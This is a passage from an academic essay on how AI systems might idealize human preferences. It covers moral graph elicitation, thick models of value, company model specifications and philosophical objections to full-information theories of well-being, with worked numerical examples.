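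The floor may also exclude less than its supporters hope. *Position* offers it as a reason for an AI not to endorse caste segregation. Accuracy would stop the AI from claiming that some castes are naturally inferior, and competence would require it to mention the harm that segregation does. But a landlord could accept both points and still want to choose tenants by caste. If the local law allowed that and applied predictably to everyone, none of the four standards would clearly forbid the AI from helping him. Forbidding it would require a further judgment that the landlord's motive is bad. The floor also allows Cal to keep his money, since he can do so honestly, lawfully and with perfectly calibrated beliefs.

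### Asking people which value is wiser

Designers could instead ask real people for these judgments. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, which works as follows:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the 2024 study, a Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework, or a user wanted to know which weapons the January 6 rioters carried.
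2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, or asks for a story from the participant's own life.
3. The chatbot discards criteria that are only means to something else and writes the rest on a "values card", which the participant can edit. One participant's criterion for the abortion question was whether the answer could help the girl find people with more life experience.
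4. A language model looks for pairs of cards in which one might improve on the other, and writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from the first value to the second.
5. Participants read three such stories each and say whether the person in each story became wiser.
6. If a majority says yes, an arrow from the first value to the second goes into the "moral graph", with a label for the situation in which it applies.
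7. An algorithm ranks the values for each situation, and a developer can then train a model to follow the highest.

Here, value A is "wiser" than value B in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B against something else that matters.

The algorithm is PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit if the values that point to it have a lot of credit. Suppose ten people endorse the move from B to A, and three others endorse the move from A to D. By direct votes, A beats D by ten to three. In a simplified PageRank, each value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score. B then has 1 point, A has 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, and D has 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57. D wins because it improves on the value that most people had already recognized as an improvement. A few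 people can therefore determine the result, whether they have an unusual insight or are making an unusual mistake.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% got as far as a values card. The finished graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The process represented them well, 89.1% of participants felt. The researchers also showed people their own value's position in the graph, alongside a value that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89% called the position fair. The graph had only one small cycle, in which people's judgments about which value was wiser led back to the starting value.

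One result suggests that the procedure can find expertise without anybody choosing the experts. A language model identified 60 conversations about the abortion question in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers counted more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under direct voting. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and one question.

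Klingefjord and colleagues present the graph as an alternative to CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must infer and simulate. Anyone can inspect the graph and trace a value back to the people who stated it. But judgments about which values are "wiser" now fill much of the role that idealization had. A person might become wiser by seeing what was really important about an old value, which is like gaining self-knowledge, or by balancing it against other concerns, which can mean caring about something new. Real people make these judgments, but mostly about characters in stories, so a participant can approve of someone else's improvement without wanting to change. If a chatbot then answers that participant according to the winning value, it applies a standard that other people chose.

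GPT-4 also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing a second group the same two values in reverse order would help test this. If that group also approved of the move from A to B, then the stories, not the values, would be producing the agreement.

The interview may settle some disagreements before voting begins. A participant who says "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up with a card about helping the girl connect her choice to her faith. Many believers would accept that as a better statement of what they meant. But a participant might sincerely think that scripture settles the question, and that respecting the girl's choice is the error the chatbot should avoid. The card would then leave out what this person cared about. Harriet's colleague would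 probably struggle to get a card in favor of watching a co-worker suffer. The procedure would exclude his malice much as Harsanyi did, but earlier and less openly.

The 2024 study didn't train a model on the graph, so its results measure what participants thought of the process, not how much they would like an AI that followed the graph. All the participants were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues note that people in Nigeria or China might not agree as readily.

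### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have to align institutions along with AI systems. For example, a person wants friendship, but a social network measures daily users, its advertisers measure views, and investors measure revenue. An AI could serve the company's intentions perfectly and still keep the person scrolling alone instead of helping them make friends.

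Edelman and colleagues think that preferences are a poor way to record what people care about, because the same recorded preference could come from love, addiction or fashion. Economists and philosophers have tried to solve this by counting only informed preferences, or only those formed under good conditions. Edelman and colleagues reply that the idea of a preference doesn't determine what counts as full information or which conditions are bad, so a theorist has to bring in a view of human flourishing to decide. Such corrections also don't explain why anyone holds the preferences that remain after the distorted ones are removed.

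Their alternative is a *thick model of value*, which records what a value is about, why someone holds it and how it relates to other values. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling people what to say. Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation. They suggest that moral graphs might one day guide AI representatives that negotiate for citizens faster than any parliament could meet, though they leave open whether the procedure would work for larger and more diverse populations. They also say 89% of participants found both the process and its output fair, but the original question was narrower and concerned where each person's own value had ended up.

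A grammar for values has to exclude some things that people want. Edelman and colleagues would leave out addictions and passing fads, and they mention acquiring wealth as merely instrumental. For most people it is, but a miser might love money for its own sake. They also want to separate real changes of value, which people "would endorse upon reflection", from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. So their objection to informed preferences also applies to thick models, since somebody must still say what good reflection involves. They accept that any such theory needs a view about good reflection and think its supporters should state it openly.

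### Consent and the norms of a role

An AI could also leave the choice of ideal to its users. *Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper, argues that preventing harm isn't enough, just as a doctor should promote health as well as treat disease. People may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to one they understand, so an AI that always gave them what they preferred could fail them. To avoid paternalism, the paper distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that others set for them. Users could authorize an AI to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, or choose one that just follows instructions.

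Ben could sign up for the first kind of help, and Cal could decline it. This is close to self-endorsed motivational idealization, except that Ben actually agrees, so the AI doesn't have to predict whether he would. He can also cancel when he sees what he gives up by being generous. Unlike CEV, *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that people's development eventually leads them to agree.

But some choices have to be made before anyone can consent to them. Cal can turn down a programme of self-improvement, but he can't choose the data his assistant was trained on. The paper proposes that developers select training data rich in helpful and cooperative conversation, and filter it for "genuine moral depth" rather than mere politeness. Whoever builds that filter needs a view about which motives are good, and the filter shapes the model that every later user receives.

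In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose an approach that would require an AI to know less about anyone's ideals. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

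Human professions already work somewhat like this. An accountant who prepares Cal's tax return should claim the deductions he is entitled to, refuse to invent others, and not send his refund to strangers. She can do this without knowing his *w* or whether he wishes it were higher. For most everyday tasks, a professional standard like hers seems a better guide than a theory of ideal desire, because it requires much less of the AI and leaves Cal to run the rest of his life.

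It is hard to decide which standards everyone would accept. People rarely negotiate as equals, so a theorist who wants a fair agreement may ask what they would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, for example, AI systems might simulate which norms other people would accept. An AI moderator could use such a simulation to see that members of a minority may reclaim a slur among themselves, even though a rule forbids the word. But what imagined people would agree to depends partly on the knowledge and motives they are imagined to have. *Position* raises the opposite problem for negotiations between people as they are. If enough of them accept corruption, they may simply agree that it is acceptable.

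### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The documents that companies write for their own models combine several of these approaches. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on what its Claude models should value and how they should behave. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) describes it as 84 pages meant to instil good judgment and ethical character in place of hard-coded rules. Joe Carlsmith, who devised the cases of Harriet and Denny, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped to write it.

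The constitution's most direct appeal to reflection is in its guidance on dependence, under which Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it unless the person has said they want to improve. Claude should also consider the goals behind a request. A user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. The bug case requires only better information about how to reach the user's goal, while the dependence case can require Claude to put someone's wish to improve ahead of their wish for a quick answer.

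Other passages state values directly. Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as pretending to like a gift. It should not undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, and should never help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, however persuasive the argument. A user can't change these rules by showing that they would endorse an exception after careful thought. The constitution resembles the floor in *Position* here.

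One test, which falls somewhere between the two, is to ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. This standard is based on a role, but it also requires Claude to imagine an idealized person whose good motives Anthropic has specified in advance. The constitution also draws on more than individual users' values. It asks that Claude's ethics stay close to values and kinds of reflection that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognize and endorse.

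OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

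That description starts from what people actually care about. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions and preferences. The model learns more about the user without asking what the user would want if they knew more. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. People might then form better-informed wishes, but they would have to do it themselves, much as Ben has to turn his own dial.

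The remaining values are standards for the model, which should respect firm safety boundaries, be truthful about what it knows and does, and consider the circumstances of the people its work affects. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits OpenAI and developers set. Cal's assistant should therefore help him pursue what matters to him, but OpenAI has decided how much strangers' interests can limit that help.

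Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and objects that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers. This is a serious weakness if a model is supposed to learn from the examples which target to follow. When a user's request, their considered wishes and their welfare all favour the same reply, a model can give that reply by following any of the three. It learns more from an example where they conflict, such as a user who asks for flattery and would still want it on reflection, but is about to spend their savings because of it.

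## Can knowledge be added without changing motives?

The model of Ann, Ben and Cal assumed that all three could learn that *b* is 20 and keep the *w* they started with. Loeb assumed something similar in remarking that we can imagine ourselves with perfect knowledge and the same motives. This seems safe when the fact concerns what is in a glass. But full-information theorists want a person to grasp vividly what every career, marriage and religion open to them would be like. Between 1988 and 1995, several philosophers argued that nobody could take all that in and still be a good guide to what the original person wants. If learning on that scale always changes a person's motives, no idealization is purely informational, and a designer who means only to inform Cal is also choosing what Cal will care about.

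Only some of their objections support this conclusion. Some suggest that learning changes motives, but others suggest only that an informed advisor also needs a motive, such as concern for the person they advise. A theorist could add that concern explicitly, and doing so need not make anyone kinder to strangers.

### The same facts in words and pictures

Brandt wanted people to confront their desires with the relevant facts, represented as vividly as possible. In his 1988 paper *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman points out that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that our desires may respond differently to each. A charity could accurately tell Denny about malaria with a table of death rates, a photograph of one child or an hour of film. Facts have to be presented in some particular way, so there may be no single answer to what Denny would want if he represented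 them vividly.

Suppose a table leaves Cal's *w* at 0.01, while a film raises it to 0.06. He has the correct value of *b*, 20, throughout. Giving is worth 0.2 to him after the table and 1.2 after the film, so he gives only if he watches the film. Now suppose we follow the film with an equally well-made one about what he could do with the money himself, and his *w* settles at 0.04. Giving is then worth 0.8, so he keeps his money.

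We could show Cal everything, but we would still have to choose what order to use and how much of each to show. It is also hard to say when two films are equally vivid. If we measure vividness by how strongly each film moves him, we are measuring the effect on his motives that we were trying to exclude.

Some evidence from consumer research supports Velleman's premise. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) studied product recalls and warnings about misleading advertisements. Pictures, text that evoked images, and instructions to imagine the scene all changed people's implicit attitudes (roughly, their automatic reactions) more than plain descriptive text did. This difference appeared even when images and text changed people's explicit attitudes by similar amounts, so the format perhaps had much less effect on the opinions they would state. However, an attitude to a recalled product is very different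 from an intrinsic desire.

Velleman's objection concerns information changing motives, and it is most serious for theories that require vividness. It hardly affects the case of the thirsty person, who will put down the glass whether they read the word "bleach" or see a picture of the bottle. A theorist could therefore count only the desires a person would keep however the facts were accurately presented. That would settle what to do about the bleach, but not whether Cal should give.

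### A first kiss after a thousand lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how an advisor could find out what all of a person's possible lives would be like, and concluded that the full-information approach was "unworkable". In 2009, however, Sobel defended the reason for idealizing against Enoch's criticism.

The advisor could read accurate reports of these lives. But Sobel thinks that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, much as a description of pineapple leaves out the taste. The advisor would therefore have to live them herself. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an advisor who already remembers many lives can't find out what a first kiss is like. She would learn only what the kiss is like for someone with a lot of experience, which wouldn't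 help her advise someone who has never been kissed.

Amnesia might solve this. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, especially if her outlook has changed. Suppose she spent one life as a contented nun and another as a contented atheist. When both sets of memories return, she will presumably have some view about God, and one of the lives may look like a waste. Sobel also objects that the process might drive her insane. We could require her to stay sane, but anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might be unable to survive the process sane.

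The first kiss example shows that one mind may be unable to hold two pieces of knowledge at once. The advisor lacks only an experience, so the example doesn't show that her motives have changed. The nun and the atheist are better evidence of a change in motives, because the memories alone don't determine which outlook the advisor will have when she gets them back. Whatever does determine her outlook will also determine which life she recommends.

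The worry about insanity depends heavily on using something like a human brain. An AI might learn about a thousand lives without living them, as a doctor can learn what usually happens to people with a disease without having it. Whether the AI would know enough depends on how much of a life's value can be known only by living it.

### Too many voices

Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so they will have a series of informed selves who may disagree. At 20, someone's informed self might want them to sail round the world, and at 50, to have built up a pension. Each could know every fact the other knows, including how much the other cares. Picking one age seems arbitrary. Combining the two views requires a way to weigh the younger self's enthusiasm against the older self's caution, and showing that the two would agree after all would take a substantial argument.

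This objection applies even if information doesn't change anyone's motives, because the two selves differ as a result of aging. Adding knowledge doesn't tell us which of them to consult, so a theorist who has avoided improving anyone's motives still chooses between sets of motives by choosing an age.

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that the same thing can happen at a single moment. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, interesting work and good relationships, and badly wants to protect the environment. Her present desires could develop into those of a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investment banker who backs green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist. Each of these ideal selves could be fully informed and consistent. The biologist and the climate scientist would probably get on, but the terrorist would despise them both.

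Horne's explanation is that information can both rule options out, as when someone learns that their gin is really petrol, and add them, as when someone who would love kiwi fruit hears of it for the first time. Ruling options out leaves fewer answers to choose between, but adding them can leave many more, because a person could come to love any number of jobs, places and causes if they knew them well enough. This may be why informational idealization looks straightforward in cases like the bleach but difficult for a whole life.

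### The advisor who thinks you would be better off dead

Sobel's fourth and most alarming objection is that an advisor who has experienced something close to perfection might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage. She might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, when she has noticed only that their life is much worse than hers.

The advisor may know exactly how much this person enjoys breakfast, so a lack of knowledge isn't obviously the problem. Making her care about the person would rule out contempt, but it might not change her advice, since a kind advisor can sincerely think that death would be a mercy. She needs the right standard for judging someone else's life as well as good will.

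Yudkowsky replied to this objection in a 2013 discussion, drawing on prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses typically hurt around 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experimenters can lead people into circular preferences because these judgments are inconsistent, so an AI would have to replace them with consistent ones anyway. The AI would also give the advisor an accurate model of the original person. She would then see that small improvements would bring that person great joy, and would stop treating their whole life as a loss compared with her own.

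Suppose a person's life is worth 60 to them and death is worth 0, while the advisor is used to a life worth 200. A consistent judge compares 60 with 0 and prefers life. An advisor who measures from her own position and counts losses double gives the person's life a score of 2 × (60 − 200) = −280. Death is also a fall from 200, so the same method gives it 2 × (0 − 200) = −400, and she should still prefer life. Death looks better if she scores it 0, but then she is not measuring both outcomes from the same position.

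Loss aversion therefore explains Sobel's advisor only if she applies it to life and not to death. She might have a different reason, such as finding limited lives degrading. Some people feel this way about living with advanced dementia, and they are not obviously mistaken. If the advisor's experiences made her feel this way about ordinary life, she would have gained a new value along with her knowledge, and making her preferences consistent wouldn't remove it. One reader in the discussion thought her obvious advice would be to raise the actual person to her level, which sounds more sensible, at least if somebody can do it.

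### Why listen to someone who cares about different things?

Connie Rosati's 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* argues first that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the advisor's wishes may not. In Norlin's explanation of the argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to fully understand how this feels to them, and that empathy may make the advisor want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

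According to Shemmer, Rosati requires that the woman at least care about the *fact* that she would want something under the right conditions. The advice itself doesn't have to appeal to her immediately. The thirsty person easily meets this requirement, since hearing that they would refuse the glass if they knew what was in it would worry them. But the woman might answer that an empathetic advisor isn't really her.

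Rosati considers that answer but doesn't find it decisive. The advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, if the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made someone seek it. But Rosati also worries that making a person fully informed would change their personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. Giving the advisor good will would not fully resolve this worry, because the advisor might have acquired an ugly idea of what is good for someone.

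The empathy example comes close to showing that knowledge requires a change of motive, but someone could know how the friends feel without caring about it. Con artists can be very good at telling what frightens a victim, and they use this to take the victim's money. Rosati could reply that con artists don't *fully* grasp the fear. But that would make the woman's advisor kinder by definition, and it would be hard to test, since we could describe anyone who remained unmoved as not having fully understood.

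Sarch (2011) rejects Rosati's starting point, the internalist view that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. Sarch examines five arguments Rosati gives for internalism and finds that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, the woman's indifference doesn't prevent the advisor's verdict from being correct. But Railton relied on a version of internalism to keep a person's good from being alien to them. Without internalism, Cal's indifference to strangers is a weaker reason for leaving his motives alone.

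Rosati also claims that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may hold a personal ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a theorist can count the ideal as one of them. Ben's advisor would then start from motives that include his wish to be more generous. This seems right about Ben, but it makes the theory look more like self-endorsed motivational idealization, because the advisor can now use one of Ben's motives to correct another.

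### How much information is enough?

In a 1995 paper, Don Loeb argued that the two best-known versions of the theory fail in different ways. Brandt limited the facts to what people could know at the time. Loeb thought this made a person's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. For instance, smoking would have been good for an eager smoker in 1850, because no fact available then would have put him off. Railton avoids this problem by giving A+ all the facts. But it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and a person who managed it might have little connection left to the original person's motives.

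Loeb also doubted that human psychology allows for a fully informed person. One reply is that physics allows minds with far more memory than ours, so the limits of the human brain don't settle the question. However, an engineer could enlarge Lonnie's mind in many ways. One design might speed up both his emotions and his reasoning, while another might speed up only his reasoning. The two resulting versions of Lonnie-Plus could know the same facts but have different wishes. The facts about Lonnie wouldn't determine which design the engineer should choose.

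As a compromise, Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is *capable* of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. The woman who criticizes her friends would learn as much about their feelings as she could with the sensibilities she has. This avoids giving her a new personality, but then different things could be good for two people in the same situation simply because one has less imagination. Some people will find that realistic, but it means that a designer who wanted to keep her motives unchanged would also have to leave her ignorant of some things.

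### A person with every taste

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of an ideal advisor may not be coherent. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because a person's tastes don't depend on which one she eats. Choosing whether to live as someone who notices and shares other people's feelings, or as someone stubbornly obtuse about them, is different because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

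If Rosati is right, the theory has a worse problem than a change of motive. No single evaluating person would remain, so nobody could say what that person wants. Adding concern for the actual person wouldn't help much, since the advisor would still need some view about which life would be better for the actual person.

Norlin objects that Rosati never shows that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. Novelists offer some support for this objection. A good novelist can make both a sympathetic character and an obtuse one convincing, and still have a firm opinion about which she would rather be. Rosati could answer that the novelist doesn't appreciate the obtuse life as fully as someone living it. Her argument therefore depends heavily on requiring full appreciation, and a theorist who requires only a novelist's understanding can still appeal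 to such an advisor.

Shemmer gives a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. A fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then wants the actual person to convert as well. It would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert just because the informed self wants it. Shemmer argues that experience sometimes *justifies* a new preference and sometimes merely *causes* it. If I want to pass an exam and learn that my way of studying will fail, my goal gives me a reason to change how I study. If I taste vanilla and come to prefer it to chocolate, the taste has caused my new preference, but none of my earlier goals required it.

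Shemmer therefore tries limiting the advisor to advice she could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has reason to trust. This limit excludes the conversion but keeps the warning about petrol. It also protects people from advisors who dislike them. In one of Shemmer's examples, a gay man's informed self has become disgusted by homosexuality and wants his actual self to start changing his desires.

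But the rule excludes the vanilla too. Someone who has eaten only chocolate ice cream has no earlier goal that would justify preferring vanilla, unless we assume a general desire for pleasure, and Shemmer thinks a desire-based theory can't assume this without circular reasoning. So the version of the theory that best respects the actual person can't say that the ice cream they would love is good for them. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either our intuitions about well-being or the theory. An AI could at least use the rule to separate what a person learned from how learning it changed them, but it would ignore many things that people would be glad to discover.

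### A good estimate and a parliament of selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked in 2013 whether these objections also threaten CEV. They begin by arguing that an ideal-advisor theory is meant to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so it needs a plausible answer in every case. An AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for someone. Even if it can't tell whether a person would prefer being a botanist or a geologist, it can still tell that they wouldn't want to drink bleach.

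This greatly reduces the knowledge required. The AI doesn't have to know exactly what someone's first kiss would be like, just as a parent doesn't have to be 16 to guess that it will matter to their child. The distinction helps less with motives. An estimate can be close to the right answer only if there is one, and when a film and a table would lead Cal to opposite choices, it is unclear which choice the AI should estimate.

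Muehlhauser and Williamson also propose a procedure, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on what the actual person should do and trade votes with each other. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this meets three of Sobel's objections:

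- *Too many voices* stops being a reason for despair, because the parliament has a way to combine them.
- *Sudden recollection* doesn't arise, because no member has to remember a life lived with a different outlook.
- *Insanity from amnesia* doesn't arise either, since nobody undergoes the procedure.

They concede that the parliament may not meet the fourth objection. A member who has lived magnificently could still look down on the actual person, and so could a majority. No member has experienced every life, so members may misjudge the lives they haven't lived. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a parliament chosen at random could be made up mostly of mad members.

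Their last concern seems the most important for motives. Somebody has to decide which selves join the parliament. Suppose the AI simulates 100 paths, 60 of them end in heroin addiction, and the selves on those 60 all want more heroin. A parliament drawn at random from the 100 selves would probably vote for heroin. We could exclude the addicts, but we would be doing so because of what they want or how they came to want it. The members also need a rule for what happens if they fail to agree, and a bad rule could give a cruel self the same leverage that a random-dictator rule gives cruel people.

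The voting method also matters, as Horne found when considering a similar democratic solution. Suppose Greenie has nine ideal selves, who rank three careers as follows.

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Terrorist | Biologist | Banker |
| 3 | Biologist | Banker | Terrorist |
| 2 | Banker | Biologist | Terrorist |

If each self has one vote, terrorism wins with four, but it would lose five to four in a head-to-head vote against either other career. A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so the biologist wins with 12 points, against 8 for the terrorist and 7 for the banker. Horne suspects that methods like this will tend to favour moderate options, and is fairly confident that social choice theory can provide a workable method.

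Horne's main objection is that the actual Greenie may not care about the result. She could never carry out the calculation herself, and the selves who voted for the winner might have had incompatible reasons. Rosati's chocolate-hater could object on much the same grounds. Horne would instead let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust, as someone might choose a trustee. Greenie could choose the climate scientist because that life seems familiar, or she could see the terrorist and realize that this is what she has been looking for all along.

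Horne argues that the actual person's ignorance does no harm at this stage, because every candidate is already informed and rational. This restores the connection with what the person cares about, but only by having them make the final choice based on their present motives. The trustee model also requires a person to survey all of their ideal selves, which Horne admits is impossible. An AI that tried to carry it out would have to describe those selves to Greenie, and would face Velleman's problem again when choosing whether to describe them in a paragraph or a film.

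### Heroin and present values

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the best judge of a life is whoever has lived it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that overpowering desire as a reason to give him heroin now. He wants the AI to know that the desire would arise, and to judge that future by his *present* values, including whatever he now thinks about having new desires and satisfying them.

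We can write this as

*V*(*o*) = *U*₀(*o*) + *λ* × *S*(*o*),

where *U*₀ is how much the person now wants outcome *o* for its own sake, leaving aside any new desires they would have in it. *S* is how far that outcome would satisfy those new desires, and *λ* is the weight they now give to satisfying them. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | *U*₀ | *S* | *V* if *λ* = 0.2 | *V* if *λ* = 0.5 |
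| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied with heroin | −100 | 50 | −90 | −75 |
| Tries pineapple | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Has a child | −10 | 30 | −4 | 5 |

An AI that considered only *S* would recommend heroin above everything else. If it used the person's present values, it would recommend pineapple and reject heroin at either value of *λ*. Having a child is a less clear case, because this person doesn't want children now but would probably love one. The result depends on *λ*, which is how much they care about the desires of the parent they would become. Since *λ* is one of their motives, more facts about babies don't settle the question.

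This looks like the best available answer to the claim that nobody can add knowledge without changing motives. The AI can predict that someone would crave heroin without anyone involved having to crave it. It also avoids a difficulty described in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Suppose you will prefer whichever of two lives you choose, or will always wish you had chosen the other. If those preferences set the standard, the standard changes with the choice. Present values give the AI a fixed standard for now, but in ten years the person's values may have changed, and then the problem of Sobel's many voices returns.

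The formula can also partly answer Zhuang, who imagines David, miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could know that David's idealized self would want him to go. If we can't know, Railton's theory seems to rest on a desire it hasn't explained. If we know because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we know only because the idealized David would love the festival, the actual David may still feel nothing there. On Yudkowsky's approach, the AI has to predict how the *actual* David would respond if he went. This approach does depend on David's present values, but an AI designer, unlike Railton, doesn't need to avoid that.

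Yudkowsky admits that this moves Sobel's problem more than it solves it. The AI still has to represent how someone cares about their future selves without simply adopting those selves' desires. It also has to judge conscious experiences without having them, and he said he had no good idea how to do that. An accurate enough simulation of a person might itself be someone with interests, as Muehlhauser and Williamson also note.

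Judging by present values can also be too conservative. A person who despises classical music, and thinks anyone who enjoys it has become a snob, may give no weight to the pleasure they would get from it. Sidgwick and Brandt would have let a vivid encounter with the music change this person's mind. Yudkowsky's rule lets the AI predict the encounter but judges it by the person's present values. This protects the person if the encounter would merely make them like the music, but traps them in their present view if it would teach them something about it.

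### How to tell

Researchers could test some of this by giving two groups the same facts about a choice, one in text and the other in film, and then swapping the materials so that everyone has seen both. If the groups ended up wanting the same things for their own sake, the format and order would matter much less than Velleman feared. If their motives still differed despite their having the same information, the order in which they learned the facts would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to check again some months later, since the effect of a film might wear off.

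Whole lives are harder to study. Researchers cannot assign people to become nuns, and those who have left a convent are not a random sample of those who entered. An AI could vary the order of lives in a simulation, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real people, and they would have the least evidence about the unfamiliar lives they most wanted to know about.

Even with perfect predictions, we would have to decide what counts as knowledge. Suppose we knew for certain that the film would raise Cal's *w* to 0.06 and the table would leave it at 0.01. Someone who thinks that understanding a stranger's suffering includes being moved by it will say that only the film informed him, while someone who thinks he understood fully from the table will say that the film changed what he wanted. They could therefore disagree about which version of Cal an AI should follow, even if they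 agree about what each version would do.

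## Would full information make people care more about others?

If learning enough about strangers always led people to care about them, Cal's informed wishes would already be generous, and designers would have much less to disagree about. But if he could learn everything and still care no more about strangers than he does now, whoever chooses between idealizing his knowledge and idealizing his motivation also decides what happens to his money.

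Information can lead someone to give by correcting their belief about *b*, which is all Ann needs, or by raising *w*, which Cal needs. Most experiments measure whether people give more or support different policies, and either change could produce those results.

### If Cal ought to give

Full information might include moral facts, if there are any, as well as facts about malaria. If one moral fact is that Cal ought to give, a fully informed Cal would know it. Firth's reason for leaving moral facts out doesn't apply here, because nobody is using Cal to define what is right.

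Whether this would move Cal depends on whether *motivational internalism* is true. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. (The internalism Railton relied on is a separate claim, about what can be good for a person.) *Externalists* think someone can make a moral judgment without any such motivation. On their view, moral judgments usually move people because most people also have desires such as sympathy or a wish to be moral.

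The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains Michael Smith's argument for internalism. In the example, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and has joined protests outside a clinic, but Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, and Thomson shouldn't need a second argument to make her want to stop. Internalists can explain this easily because, on their view, the new motive comes with the new judgment. Externalists have to say that Jones already wanted to do whatever is right and has now changed her mind about what that is. Smith objects that good people care directly about justice or their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies for the externalists that a person can want to be moral and also respond directly to someone's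 need. A desire to help that began as a desire to be moral can also come to work independently of it.

Either explanation could give Cal a new motive, but the motive might be too weak. Let *m* be the motivation that comes with judging that he ought to give, measured in units of his own benefit. He now gives when

*w* × *b* + *m* > 1.

With *w* at 0.01 and *b* at 20, *m* has to be above 0.8 for Cal to give, and internalism implies only that *m* is above zero. J. L. Mackie attributed a much stronger view to Plato, on which knowing the good overrides every contrary inclination. On that view, Cal would give, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers all seem to reject it, and most take no position on how strong moral motivation is. Someone could therefore believe in moral facts, accept internalism, and still expect the informed Cal to keep his money.

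### The amoralist

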